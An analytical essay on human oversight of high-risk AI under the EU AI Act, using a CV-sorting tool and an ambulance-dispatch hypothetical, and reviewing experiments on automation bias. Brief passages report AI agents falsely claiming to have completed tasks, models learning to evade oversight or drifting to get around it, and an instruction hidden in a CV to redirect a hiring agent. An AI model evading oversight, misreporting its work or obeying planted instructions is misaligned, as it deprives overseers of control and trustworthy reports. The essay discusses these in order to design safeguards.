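Article 26 does not expressly ban the retailer from using the CV sorter if its recruiters can't interpret the scores or stop the rejection emails. But the retailer could hardly use it that way for long without breaking one of its duties.

If the tool has working controls and clear explanations, but the recruiters lack the training or access rights to use them, the retailer breaches paragraph 2. It probably breaches paragraph 1 too, because it is not carrying out the oversight measures in the instructions.

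The answer is less certain if the tool has no usable stop control or explanation. The retailer could argue that paragraph 2 concerns the qualities of its staff, and that it need only carry out the measures the provider indicated. But arguably no one can fill the role that paragraph 2 describes, because authority to stop a tool means little if the tool cannot be stopped. Paragraph 5 settles many of these cases, because once a recruiter reports that emails kept going out after they pressed the stop button, the retailer has reason to suspect a risk and must report the problem and suspend use.

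Scores that nobody can interpret are a harder problem because any harm may not be visible. Paragraph 5 applies when use "may result" in a risk, so a lack of evidence of unfair rankings may not excuse the retailer. Staff who cannot interpret the scores have little chance of finding such evidence. Where the tool decides who gets an interview, the safer course is to suspend it until the software company provides a usable explanation.

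AI agents, which carry out a series of actions on their own, make the problem worse. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticises Article 14 for assuming that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that it is technically possible to stop or reverse its actions. For agents that take irreversible actions, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls for confirmation prompts and for limits on automation that the deployer can adjust. A retailer whose agent messages candidates and books interviews could set it to ask for approval before rejecting anyone. If the product has no such setting, the retailer should not let the agent reject candidates.

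The Act does not require the retailer to repeat the conformity assessment or examine the model. The retailer can normally rely on the provider's declaration of conformity, the CE marking and the accuracy figures in the instructions. But these cover only the intended purpose, and the provider will usually have made the assessment itself. They also don't show whether the retailer's own staff are competent, and the retailer can't use them as an excuse once experience contradicts them.

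A short trial before launch would expose many of these problems. Recruiters could use dummy applications to try to explain five scores in their own words, override a ranking and stop the tool. The Act does not expressly require deployers to run this trial, but a retailer that skips it may not discover that the stop button doesn't work until real applicants receive rejections.

### Whether the overseer is there to take the blame

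Critics of human oversight suspect that companies have a person oversee the machine so that there is someone to blame when it fails. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gave this idea its best-known name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and its designers.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which gave them false information. News reports nevertheless blamed human error.

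Her account of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, is closer to Article 14. Under the certification rules she describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. When the handover goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system left to blame. The users of a CV sorter could be blamed in the same way if its override works as documented but they have 36 seconds per file.

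Elish studied public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability, and she does not claim that operators always take the blame. For example, after the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the manufacturer faced the lawsuits. The technicians could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain, and months of inquiries had traced it to the software before the accidents became widely known.

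Melanie Fink, a European law scholar at Leiden University, makes a similar criticism of Article 14. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, she argues that the overseer risks becoming a "liability sponge" (a term Elish also uses), absorbing responsibility for failures they could not realistically prevent. She also warns that more intensive oversight could lead to weaker safeguards elsewhere. Her chapter on Article 14, as described in Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026), assesses whether oversight is effective by the overseer's authority, their working environment and how well they understand the system. Fink says that civil servants who are formally accountable but lack the understanding or time to influence a decision have been set up for failure. She thinks people are poor at checking the accuracy of algorithmic outputs, but can give those affected a hearing.

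*Better together*, an article on fairness and the AI Act, identifies accountability as one of three arguments for human oversight, since a person, unlike an AI system, can answer for a decision. Holding the overseer accountable is fair only if they could have changed the result.

Defenders of the Act can reply that it places its duties on organisations. The duties fall on "operators", which covers providers, deployers, product manufacturers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. A recruiter employed by the retailer uses the tool under the retailer's authority and is none of these, so a regulator can't fine the recruiter under the Act for approving a bad ranking. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes the same view of a lender whose AI agent froze customers' accounts after a reviewer, who saw 300 proposals a day, approved the freezes. The lender remains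 accountable under data protection law despite the reviewer's approval. According to the book, no court has yet divided responsibility between an agent's principal and its reviewer.

This protects the recruiter less than it seems to. A freelance recruiter who buys the tool for their own business is both deployer and overseer, and so has all the deployer's duties. *Judges-in-the-loop* considers judges who oversee the systems their courts deploy and who also have professional responsibilities. The Act does not rule out an employee being dismissed, sued for negligence or prosecuted under national law. JOLT Digest recounts that after one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in the United States in 2018, Uber reached a civil settlement and prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide.

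Article 26(2) gives an employee a useful argument. If the retailer allowed 36 seconds per file, its own breach helps to explain the recruiter's mistake. But Article 26(2) gives the recruiter no right to refuse the role or demand more time, and the weight of the argument in a dismissal case depends on national law. Article 2(11) allows member states to adopt rules more favourable to workers where employers use AI, so a country could probably bar employers from disciplining overseers they had failed to equip.

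Better-designed tools can increase the recruiter's exposure to liability. The Therac-25 technicians could say they had no way of knowing, but a recruiter who was shown a warning about unreadable CVs can't. A log of 300 approvals at eight seconds each could be evidence of either a careless recruiter or an impossible workload, and the retailer holds most of the evidence about the workload. A recruiter who cannot do the job properly in the time allowed should therefore tell the retailer in writing and keep a copy.

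## When an opaque design breaches the duty

People often use "black box" for any AI system they cannot oversee, whether its design is opaque or uncontrollable. An opaque design keeps the overseer from knowing what the system is doing or why, while an uncontrollable one gives the overseer no usable way to override or stop it in time. A system can have one fault without the other. The CV sorter could run on a model that nobody can interpret and still hold every rejection email until the recruiter releases it. A system that disconnects overloaded power lines acts within a few milliseconds, so engineers could not step in even if they had documented every rule it follows.

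The two faults affect different parts of Article 14(4). Points (a) and (c) concern knowledge (understanding the system and interpreting its output), while points (d) and (e) concern control (overriding and stopping it). A provider cannot make up for a failure in one by doing well in the other, because a recruiter must be able both to recognise when something is going wrong and to stop it. Point (b), on automation bias, fits neither group neatly, though a recruiter given an opaque score has little to weigh against it.

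| Design | Fault | Points of Article 14(4) most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Model whose outputs nobody can explain | Opaque | (a), (c) |
| Information withheld as a trade secret | Opaque | (a), (c) |
| Override missing or out of the overseer's reach | Uncontrollable | (d), (e) |
| Action too fast for people, or irreversible | Uncontrollable | (d), (e) |
| Behaviour that changes untraceably after release | Opaque, and often uncontrollable too | (a), then (c) to (e) |

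### Whether Article 14 requires explainable models

Suppose the CV sorter gives one applicant 82 and another 71, and even the software company cannot tell why. Whether this breaches points (a) and (c) depends on whether Article 14 requires explainable models. The article never uses the word "explain", and lawyers can argue for either reading.

The argument that the Act requires explanations rests on the wording of Article 14(4). The overseer must be able to "properly understand" the system's capacities and limitations and "correctly interpret" its output. The transparency duty in Article 13 supports the same reading. It is hard to say that a recruiter has correctly interpreted a score of 82 if nobody knows what produced it. The Act's history offers some support too. *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) traces the duty back to the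 Commission's 2018 AI strategy, under which people should be able to retrace the steps behind an AI system's decisions, or at least the basis for them. Explanations also make it easier to use an override. aai-institute's *Human Oversight*, which matches engineering practices to the points of Article 14(4), treats explanations as the basis on which a person decides whether to use or disregard an output.

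The argument against finding a breach is that the overseer does not have to know how the system works inside. Point (a) refers to what the system can and cannot do, which a person can know without understanding its inner workings. Under point (c), the overseer takes into account "the interpretation tools and methods available" (in the copy of the Act on euaiact.com), so the legislator seems to have expected some systems to have better tools than others. The overseer needs all five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". And when the legislator wanted people to receive explanations, it wrote a separate right to one.

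A provider can also argue that people oversee many things by checking their results. A doctor can rely on a blood test without understanding the chemistry, as long as they know what the result means and how often the test is wrong. The recruiter could likewise use known error rates, spot checks and comparisons between groups of applicants. Griesel and Matschak report that the expert group that advised the Commission before the Act thought intensive testing might compensate for weaker human supervision.

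Overseeing a hiring tool by its results, however, misses most wrongful rejections, because the retailer learns how the people it hired perform but never how the people it rejected would have performed. Good results in one place may also not carry over to another. *Regulating AI Agents* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. An improved version did much better than the first at Anthropic's offices, but at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. The recruiter also cannot learn from an error rate which of today's 400 scores are wrong, although point (d) requires that the recruiter be able to depart from the output "in any particular situation".

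Article 14 therefore probably doesn't ban opaque models, but it does require enough information for the overseer to recognise when not to trust a particular output. Without explaining the model's mathematics, the CV sorter could show which facts it took from the CV, how precise the score is, and whether the applicant resembles anyone in the test data. If the recruiter would still miss serious errors with this information, the software company needs a model it can explain or a narrower purpose for its product. No court has decided the point, and a stricter reading is possible.

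It makes more sense to read "available" as referring to the tools that exist in the field than to those that come with the product. Otherwise, a provider could reduce its duty by supplying no tools, which would defeat paragraph 1. Under the broader reading, a provider that leaves out a workable tool would need a good reason.

A large language model's written reasoning does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. If the product uses such a model, the provider should test whether the reasoning accounts for the score before showing it to the recruiter as an explanation.

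### Information withheld as a trade secret

The software company might know exactly why its tool prefers one applicant to another but refuse to tell the retailer, because a competitor could copy the method. For the recruiter, this secrecy is as bad as an inscrutable model, and it puts compliance with the same points (a) and (c) at risk. Secrecy is harder to defend, because the company could explain the tool and has chosen not to.

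Article 14 has no exception for trade secrets. The company usually won't need one, because the recruiter does not need the source code or the exact weight of each factor. The company can disclose that career breaks lower the score, and that the tool makes more mistakes with applicants who have had them, without revealing how the tool calculates the score. But if the recruiter needs a particular fact to spot a wrong ranking, the company must provide it, perhaps under a confidentiality agreement, or find another way to make the oversight effective.

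The software company often lacks the information too, because it built its product on another firm's general-purpose AI model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot. Article 53(1)(b) requires the model's provider to give companies building on it enough documentation to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to comply with their duties under the Act. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, including the model's architecture, the format of its inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data.

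The minimum would not help a recruiter much. The software company can argue that it is entitled to more, because Article 53 refers to the information it needs for its own compliance, which includes compliance with Article 14. On this basis, it could ask about the model's known failures in ranking people. The model's supplier can reply that Article 53 also protects its trade secrets. The duty also does not cover most free and open-source models. *Regulating AI Agents* considers the disclosure rules too limited for hands-on oversight of agents. The paper also finds little help in the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which lists the ability to evade human oversight as a source of risk but does not discuss model-level emergency stops.

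Article 25(4) gives the software company a better basis for negotiation. It requires the company and its supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance that the company needs to comply fully. The Act does not set out the terms in detail, so the company should at least ask for:

- known failure modes in similar uses, and access for its own tests
- notice before the supplier changes the model, with time to test the new version
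- the right to keep using the tested version in the meantime
- the records it needs to investigate a wrong output.

A small company may not get these terms from a large supplier. It can complain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, but its own duty under Article 14 still applies in the meantime. The company would have to test the model until it knows the limits well enough, choose another model, or not sell the product for use in hiring.

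### An override that is missing or out of reach

A CV sorter breaches Article 14(4)(d) if it sends rejections that nobody can prevent or change. If nobody can halt it either, it also breaches point (e). Even perfect documentation would not remedy these breaches.

More often, a control exists but in a form the overseer cannot use. For example, only the provider's engineers may be able to reverse a decision, the recruiter may have to fill in a two-page form for each change, or the only way to deal with one applicant's wrong score may be a button that stops the tool for every vacancy in the country. The provider is responsible for these obstacles because it designed them. The retailer is at fault only if it withholds access to a good control.

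A written instruction to an AI model is not a control in this sense. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues, in discussing security, that a model may ignore an instruction not to delete files, so the provider should withhold the technical permission to delete them. The paper applies the same logic to oversight. A model may have learnt to evade oversight from examples in its training data, or because its training rewarded evasion, and may do so even when its instructions clearly forbid it. An agent that should ask the recruiter before rejecting anyone should therefore have no means of sending a rejection without the recruiter's approval. Recital 73 supports this by calling for both constraints that the system cannot override and a system that "is responsive to the human operator" (text from artificialintelligenceact.eu).

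### Action that is too fast or cannot be undone

A fast system may not satisfy point (e), because it may finish before anyone can press the stop button. A system with irreversible effects may not satisfy the part of point (d) about reversing an output. But the time that matters is between the output and the harm, however quickly the system computes. The CV sorter can rank 400 people in a second without causing trouble if the emails go out two days later. If it sends them at once, the recruiter has no time to intervene, even though the model and the ranking are the same.

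According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, whether Article 14 requires a person to approve an action beforehand depends on the risk that would remain without approval. The paper treats only the two-person check for biometric identification as fixed. It considers later review insufficient if an agent's action is irreversible and its effects would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. On this reading, an agent that permanently rejects applicants probably needs prior approval, while one that books a meeting room does not.

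AI agents make both problems worse because they take many actions in a row, sometimes together with other agents. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that an automatic kill switch works only if its designers can predict what should trigger it, which is difficult when an agent meets new situations. Undoing the agent's work requires a safe earlier state to return to, and there may not be one once the agent has sent messages or paid someone. The overseer may also not receive an accurate account of what happened. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites a study of deployed agents, some of which reported completing a task when the state of the underlying system contradicted this.

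Requiring approval for every step would remove most of the benefit of using an agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* instead proposes that the software hold only the risky action and any later steps that depend on it. While a rejection waits for the recruiter's approval, the agent can keep arranging interviews with other applicants.

The paper also reports a rule of thumb that Spain's data protection authority published in February 2026. An agent without human oversight should not combine processing input from untrusted sources, access to sensitive data, and autonomous action that affects people. The authority was interpreting data protection law, but the rule is also useful for Article 14. A hiring agent can easily combine all three, because it reads documents from strangers, holds their personal data and decides whom to reject. Someone could even hide an instruction to the agent in a CV.

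### Behaviour that changes untraceably after release

If a system keeps changing after the provider has tested it, the overseer's knowledge of its limits goes out of date. This threatens compliance with point (a), and also with points (c) to (e) if a score no longer means what it did or the system responds differently to commands.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* distinguishes changes in a system's behaviour by how far the provider foresaw them. An agent that chooses among documented tools, or looks up information before it answers, is behaving as planned, so the original conformity assessment covers it. A model that keeps learning from recruiters' decisions may have undergone a substantial modification if the provider did not assess this learning in advance. The hardest cases involve agents that find new ways to use their tools, build up a memory that gradually shifts their behaviour, or learn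 to get around oversight. For example, a hiring agent might start to favour applicants who reply late at night because their interviews are quicker to book, without anyone having decided on the change or any software update to show when it began.

The paper concludes that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their drift is untraceable. A provider must be able to show that its system still behaves as it did when assessed. A provider that can't detect when the behaviour has moved outside the assessed limits cannot show this, and so fails the requirements on oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring after sale. The paper, which dates from April 2026, describes these requirements as already binding, but they apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

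The reasoning is convincing, but it covers only agents whose drift nobody can trace, and the paper describes a way to trace it. The provider saves the agent's tools, memory and rules at regular intervals, compares its behaviour with the original test results, and reassesses the agent when the difference passes a set threshold. Choosing that threshold is difficult. The paper finds almost no validated methods for evaluating groups of agents, and it cites research in which their performance declined measurably but unevenly, in ways that existing monitoring tools are not designed to detect.

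*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* is more optimistic about agents in general. It accepts that people cannot usefully follow every action and proposes that they do much of the oversight in advance. Before the agent starts, the person in charge sets the rules and values it must follow and the conditions under which it must hand a matter back. Afterwards, that person reviews what the agent did and why, and revises the rules. In the paper's example, an agent handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. She could not approve each reply without losing the benefit of the agent, but she could require it to pass certain kinds of message to her.

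The paper matches this approach to Article 14(4). A record that the person can inspect supports point (a). Rules that the agent stores with their reasons support point (c). The ability to change the rules supports points (d) and (e), as do technical limits that stop the agent or call for a person.

Advance oversight could help many agents comply, but it would not be enough for an agent whose drift is untraceable, because the person overseeing it must be able to see afterwards whether it followed the rules. According to the paper, failure to follow the rules is the best-documented problem in practice, and written rules and regular reviews can become "oversight theatre", which looks good to a regulator but changes nothing. Article 14(1) requires effective oversight while the system is in use, so the person also needs a way to step in during operation. The paper describes advance oversight as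 an addition to live intervention.

The division of responsibility is not settled either. In the paper's account, the deployer would write the rules and the provider would build a system that can follow them. The paper leaves open whether writing the rules could count as a substantial modification, which would make the deployer a provider.

### Whether a provider can plead infeasibility

A provider might admit that nobody can effectively oversee its system and argue that no available technology would change this. Article 14 mentions feasibility only once, in paragraph 3(a), which requires the provider to build measures into the system "when technically feasible" (quoted from the copy of the Act published by DATUREX, a German data protection firm). The duty itself, in paragraph 1, has no such exception.

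It follows, on one reading, that a provider that cannot build a measure into the system must find one that the deployer can carry out, and that it may not sell the system for that use if no measure of either kind makes the oversight effective. Paragraph 2 supports this reading because oversight is meant to deal with risks that "persist despite the application of other requirements", as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* quotes it. A system that nobody can oversee lacks the safeguard meant for those risks.

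The provider's best reply probably rests on Article 8(1), under which high-risk systems must comply with the requirements taking into account their intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The provider could argue that "effectively" must therefore mean as effectively as current technology allows. It could also point out that the strict reading might ban useful products. A system that disconnects an overloaded power line has to act before any engineer can react, and forcing it to wait could cause the blackout it is meant to prevent.

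The strict reading does not have to lead to that result. Article 14 requires effective oversight, which does not always mean approving or stopping each action. Engineers can set the limits within which the power-line system acts, watch for false alarms, reconnect the line and switch the automatic function off. These measures may keep the risks acceptable, especially as they can usually reconnect a line that the system wrongly disconnected. The measures a provider must use can depend on the state of the art, but that should not excuse a provider whose system has none that work. This seems the better view, although there is a respectable argument against it based on Article 8, and no court has ruled on the question.

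The proportionality wording is also unlikely to excuse a provider. Griesel and Matschak, writing about the Commission's plans before the Act, note that because these systems are already high-risk, there is limited room to choose weak measures.

Clause 5.2.4 of the draft European standard on human oversight is headed "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention" in DIN's list of contents. A provider cannot tell from the heading alone whether the clause relaxes the duty, requires other measures instead or rules out certain designs, so nobody should rely on it as a defence without checking the full text. In any case, a standard cannot change what Article 14 requires.

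Human oversight is often infeasible only at the speed, price or level of autonomy the provider has chosen. For example, a CV sorter that rejects applicants instantly gives the recruiter no time to intervene, but hiring doesn't require instant rejections. If a provider claims that oversight was infeasible, a regulator will probably ask whether a slower version, a simpler model or a narrower purpose would have made it possible.

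### A heart attack with the wrong priority code

Suppose that in January 2028 a company starts selling a new system for emergency calls, and a regional ambulance service buys it. Within a few seconds, the system analyses what a caller says, gives the call a priority code from 1 (immediate danger to life) to 5, and sends ambulances accordingly. The dispatcher listens to the call but sees only the code, and cannot change it or stop the system. The crews follow only the system's instructions.

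In March a man having a heart attack calls with jaw pain, nausea and sweating. The system classifies his call as code 4 and sends the nearest ambulance to someone with a broken ankle. The dispatcher suspects a heart attack but has no way to act on it. When an ambulance reaches the man 50 minutes later, he is dead.

Article 14 applies to this system because point 5(d) of Annex III covers systems that classify emergency calls or set priorities for sending ambulances, and the company put the system on the market after 2 December 2027. The company cannot use the Article 6(3) exemption, because deciding which patient gets an ambulance is more than a narrow or preparatory task. The company is the provider, the ambulance service is the deployer and the dispatcher is the overseer.

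Under paragraphs 1 and 2, the dispatcher must be able to reduce the risks to life while the system is in use. A wrong priority code is the most obvious of these risks. The dispatcher could hear that something was wrong but could do nothing about it, so the oversight was not effective.

Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures that match the risks, the autonomy of the system and the context of its use. All three call for strong oversight here, since the system acts alone and its mistakes can kill within minutes. The company neither built in any measure nor identified one for the ambulance service to carry out. If its instructions had required a separate radio channel on which the dispatcher could redirect crews, the company could argue that the channel was an adequate override.

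The five abilities in paragraph 4 give results of different strength:

- Point (a): breach. The code does not show which symptoms the system recognised, how certain it was or which conditions it tends to miss, so the dispatcher cannot properly monitor it.
- Point (b): uncertain. Training might have made the dispatcher aware of automation bias, but awareness is of little use to someone who cannot change the outcome. In this case the dispatcher did not trust the code anyway.
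- Point (c): probable breach. The company can say that the dispatcher knew what code 4 means. But without any sign of how reliable the code was for this call, they could hardly interpret it correctly.
- Point (d): clear breach. The dispatcher could not disregard, override or reverse the code.
- Point (e): clear breach. The dispatcher could not interrupt the system, and the company had provided no safe state, such as a return to manual dispatch with all open calls still on the screen.

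The company will most likely argue that waiting for a dispatcher would delay every ambulance, and that the delays would kill more people than the checks would save. This may justify sending ambulances to code 1 calls automatically, but it does not justify leaving code 4 calls unchecked, because those patients have to wait anyway and a dispatcher could review the code in that time. The company could also have added a button that raises a call's priority, which would not have delayed any other decision. Effective oversight was therefore feasible, and the company would lose even if a court accepted infeasibility as a defence.

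Changing the design shows why opacity and uncontrollability need separate answers. If the company had displayed a full explanation of every code but still allowed no override, it would still clearly breach points (d) and (e). If it had added an override but still shown only the code, it would comply with point (d), at least on paper, and the dispute would be about points (a) and (c). A dispatcher who had heard the symptoms might well have used the override, but one who took over halfway through the call would have seen only a 4, with little to judge it by.

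The ambulance service has its own duties under Article 26, and it should not have put a dispatcher in charge of a system they could not influence. TechDispatch (2025), a paper by the EU's data protection supervisor, recommends giving people enough time for review and ensuring that organisations do not misuse human oversight as a fallback for responsibility when a system fails. Blaming this dispatcher would misuse oversight in that way.

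The missing override should be easy to prove from the technical documentation. A breach would be harder to prove if the system had given the dispatcher three seconds to cancel each code. An ordinary log would record the code and the time of dispatch, but *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) argues that such a log cannot show whether a person was able to intervene. To show that, the record must also include who had the authority to intervene at that moment and how much usable time they had.

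The company was in breach on all these counts from the day it put the system on the market, and would have been even if the man had lived and every ambulance had gone to the right address in time.

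## How well people oversee AI systems in experiments

The ambulance dispatcher suspected a heart attack but had no means of acting on it. Many other overseers can override the system but do not notice that an output is wrong, or notice and accept it anyway. Researchers have measured how often this happens, mostly in hiring and medicine. Their experiments did not test compliance with Article 14, but they matter to any company that counts on a human reviewer as a safeguard, because the effectiveness of oversight depends on how people use it.

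### Hiring and lending

In 2023, the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the results. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose which applicant in each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and played a game about repaying money. The professionals earned more if the applicant they picked had done well.

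One group of 460 participants decided without AI. Another 474 received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The remaining 477 received recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. This preference disappeared among those who used the fair AI, while those who used the generic, discriminatory AI discriminated against women. They did so even though the researchers had warned them that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. The fair AI did not reduce bias over nationality.

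Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, though, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a machine's advice, and found that people overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. A retailer therefore can't prove that its oversight works by showing that recruiters often reject the CV sorter's recommendations, because they may be rejecting the good ones and accepting the bad ones.

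The payment scheme limits what the experiment can show about how well people spot discrimination. Most participants would have earned more by always following either AI, and the scheme paid nothing for noticing bias. But recruiters may face similar pressure at work. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

An American experiment supports the same conclusion. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened résumés for 16 occupations alongside simulated AI models that preferred applicants of particular races. The participants' choices mirrored the AI's bias, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

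### Medical diagnosis

Oversight can be tested more clearly in medicine, because researchers often know the right answer. In a 2023 experiment that Bauer cites, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for a torn knee ligament in 200 MRI scans. Each clinician read every scan twice, once with an AI's diagnosis and once without, in random order and two weeks apart. With the AI, average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, but the clinicians still made 290 mistakes. In 132 of these (45.5%), a clinician who had been right alone gave a wrong diagnosis after seeing a wrong one from the AI. The researchers attributed these errors to automation bias, and Bauer calls the result exactly the kind of failure that Article 14(4)(b) anticipates.

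The 45.5% is a share of the mistakes that remained, not of all readings. The AI also corrected 833 mistakes, more than six times as many as it caused. The cases that matter most for oversight are those in which the AI was wrong and the clinician had been right without it. These made up about 7% of the 8,000 readings, and clinicians went along with the AI in roughly a quarter of them. The AI misled specialists less often, an average of 1.6 times each, compared with 4.5 times for each doctor without specialist training.

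A mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues produced far worse results. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings otherwise | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
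|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to the review, these figures should not be applied directly to practice, because the system was simulated. The results also differed between the two experiments. How well people catch errors seems to depend heavily on the task, the reader and how the system has performed so far, so a provider cannot rely on a reassuring figure from someone else's product.

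How well people oversee an AI system also depends on how hard its output is to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another 2026 review, reports that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to check independently. This is a practical reason to worry about opaque designs. For example, a recruiter who would have to reread a whole file to check a score has more reason to accept it.

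### People and AI together, compared with either alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the usual reference for an overall picture. This meta-analysis pools the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports differences as Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two groups in standard deviations. A value of 0.2 is considered small and 0.8 large.

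People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). This second gap was slightly larger in tasks that required a choice between fixed options, as most oversight does.

When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance compared with the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same research team. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI scored 73% and people 81%, and together they scored 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI again scored 73% but people only 55%, and together they scored 69%. This is probably because people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI.

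This is a problem for the oversight duty in Article 14 because AI has improved a great deal since those experiments, and a human reviewer may now lower average accuracy in tasks where one used to raise it. Oversight would still have a purpose, since a system can be accurate on average while treating a small group unfairly. But a provider should know which errors its overseers can catch better than the system can.

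In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same experiments and reached a more hopeful conclusion. The typical experiment was a single session with a median of 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included any condition with feedback. In those conditions, people and AI together tended to do slightly better than either alone (g = 0.12), while without feedback they tended to do worse (g = −0.17). Neither figure was clearly different from zero, and none of the experiments varied feedback directly, so other differences between the experiments could explain the pattern.

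If people need feedback to oversee AI systems well, hiring is a difficult setting for oversight, because recruiters get no feedback on the applicants they reject.

### Whether explanations help people reject wrong outputs

In a trial published in the medical journal JAMA in December 2023, explanations of an AI's predictions did little to protect clinicians from its errors. According to Miliard's *JAMA research*, hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from more than a dozen US states diagnosed patients in written cases with the help of an AI that read images. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that a systematically biased AI lowered their accuracy by over 11 percentage points, and by about nine points when it also explained its predictions. The difference between the two drops was not statistically significant, according to AuntMinnieEurope's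 *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, and the researchers doubted whether clinicians could serve as a failsafe against flawed AI. When a sound AI explained its predictions, accuracy was over four points above the baseline.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) offers the best recent evidence in favour of explanations. In the experiment, 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each. A control group worked alone, and the others received GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three forms: a bare answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the bare answer.

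Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing a model's reasoning helps doctors identify and correct its errors, but their figures support this only weakly. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists who saw the reasoning followed the model in 30.4% of cases, and those who saw only the answer did so in 30.6%. Part of the gain from showing reasoning may have come from better advice, because the model was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it did not. The advantage remained after one statistical adjustment for this difference, but not in a comparison limited to cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format.

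The list of possible diagnoses was harmful. Radiologists who saw it followed wrong diagnoses that came with wrong explanations 80% of the time. Doctors use such lists to keep an open mind, so a designer might well have chosen this format for safety.

The reanalysis by Berger and colleagues may explain why the evidence conflicts. In experiments that gave people explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). In experiments that gave both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better than either alone (g = 0.30), though there were only 24 such comparisons. People may need to see explanations turn out right and wrong before they can tell good ones from bad ones.

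For the CV sorter, this means a screen showing what counted for and against an applicant can help the recruiter interpret the score, as Article 14(4)(c) requires, without making them better at catching wrong scores. The software company would have to test separately whether the screen helps with that.

### What has improved detection

Far more people recommend remedies than measure their effects. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, an October 2026 overview of reviews, found that the reviews mostly present remedies as recommendations or design principles, without pooling evidence on whether they work. Individual experiments, however, provide some figures.

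Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing how confident the AI is made no significant difference overall. The clinicians reading knee scans had a colour-coded confidence display, but the AI still misled them most often when the display showed low confidence.

The same researchers therefore considered hiding the AI's diagnosis when it was more likely to mislead than to help. From their existing results, they estimated that withholding it for 16 of the 200 scans would have prevented 41.7% of the errors from automation bias and lost only 3.2% of the corrections, but total mistakes would have fallen by only 8.6%. They did not run a new test with clinicians. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a 2026 simulation, suggests that the method helps when people outperform the AI but is worse than showing every prediction when the AI is better. A hiring tool could use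 the method by showing no score for a CV unlike any in its test data, so that the recruiter has to read the CV.

In the résumé experiment, bias fell by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, which is meant to reveal unconscious preferences. *Check the box!*, a study of AI-based preselection of job applicants, found that decision quality depended on how intensively people checked the AI's output, and that the organisation of the work and the design of the tool both played a part.

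A lighter workload would plausibly help, though the evidence for it here is less direct. Laux and Ruschemeier list workload and task complexity among the factors psychologists associate with automation bias, but none of the results above shows how many more errors a recruiter would catch with 100 files instead of 400.

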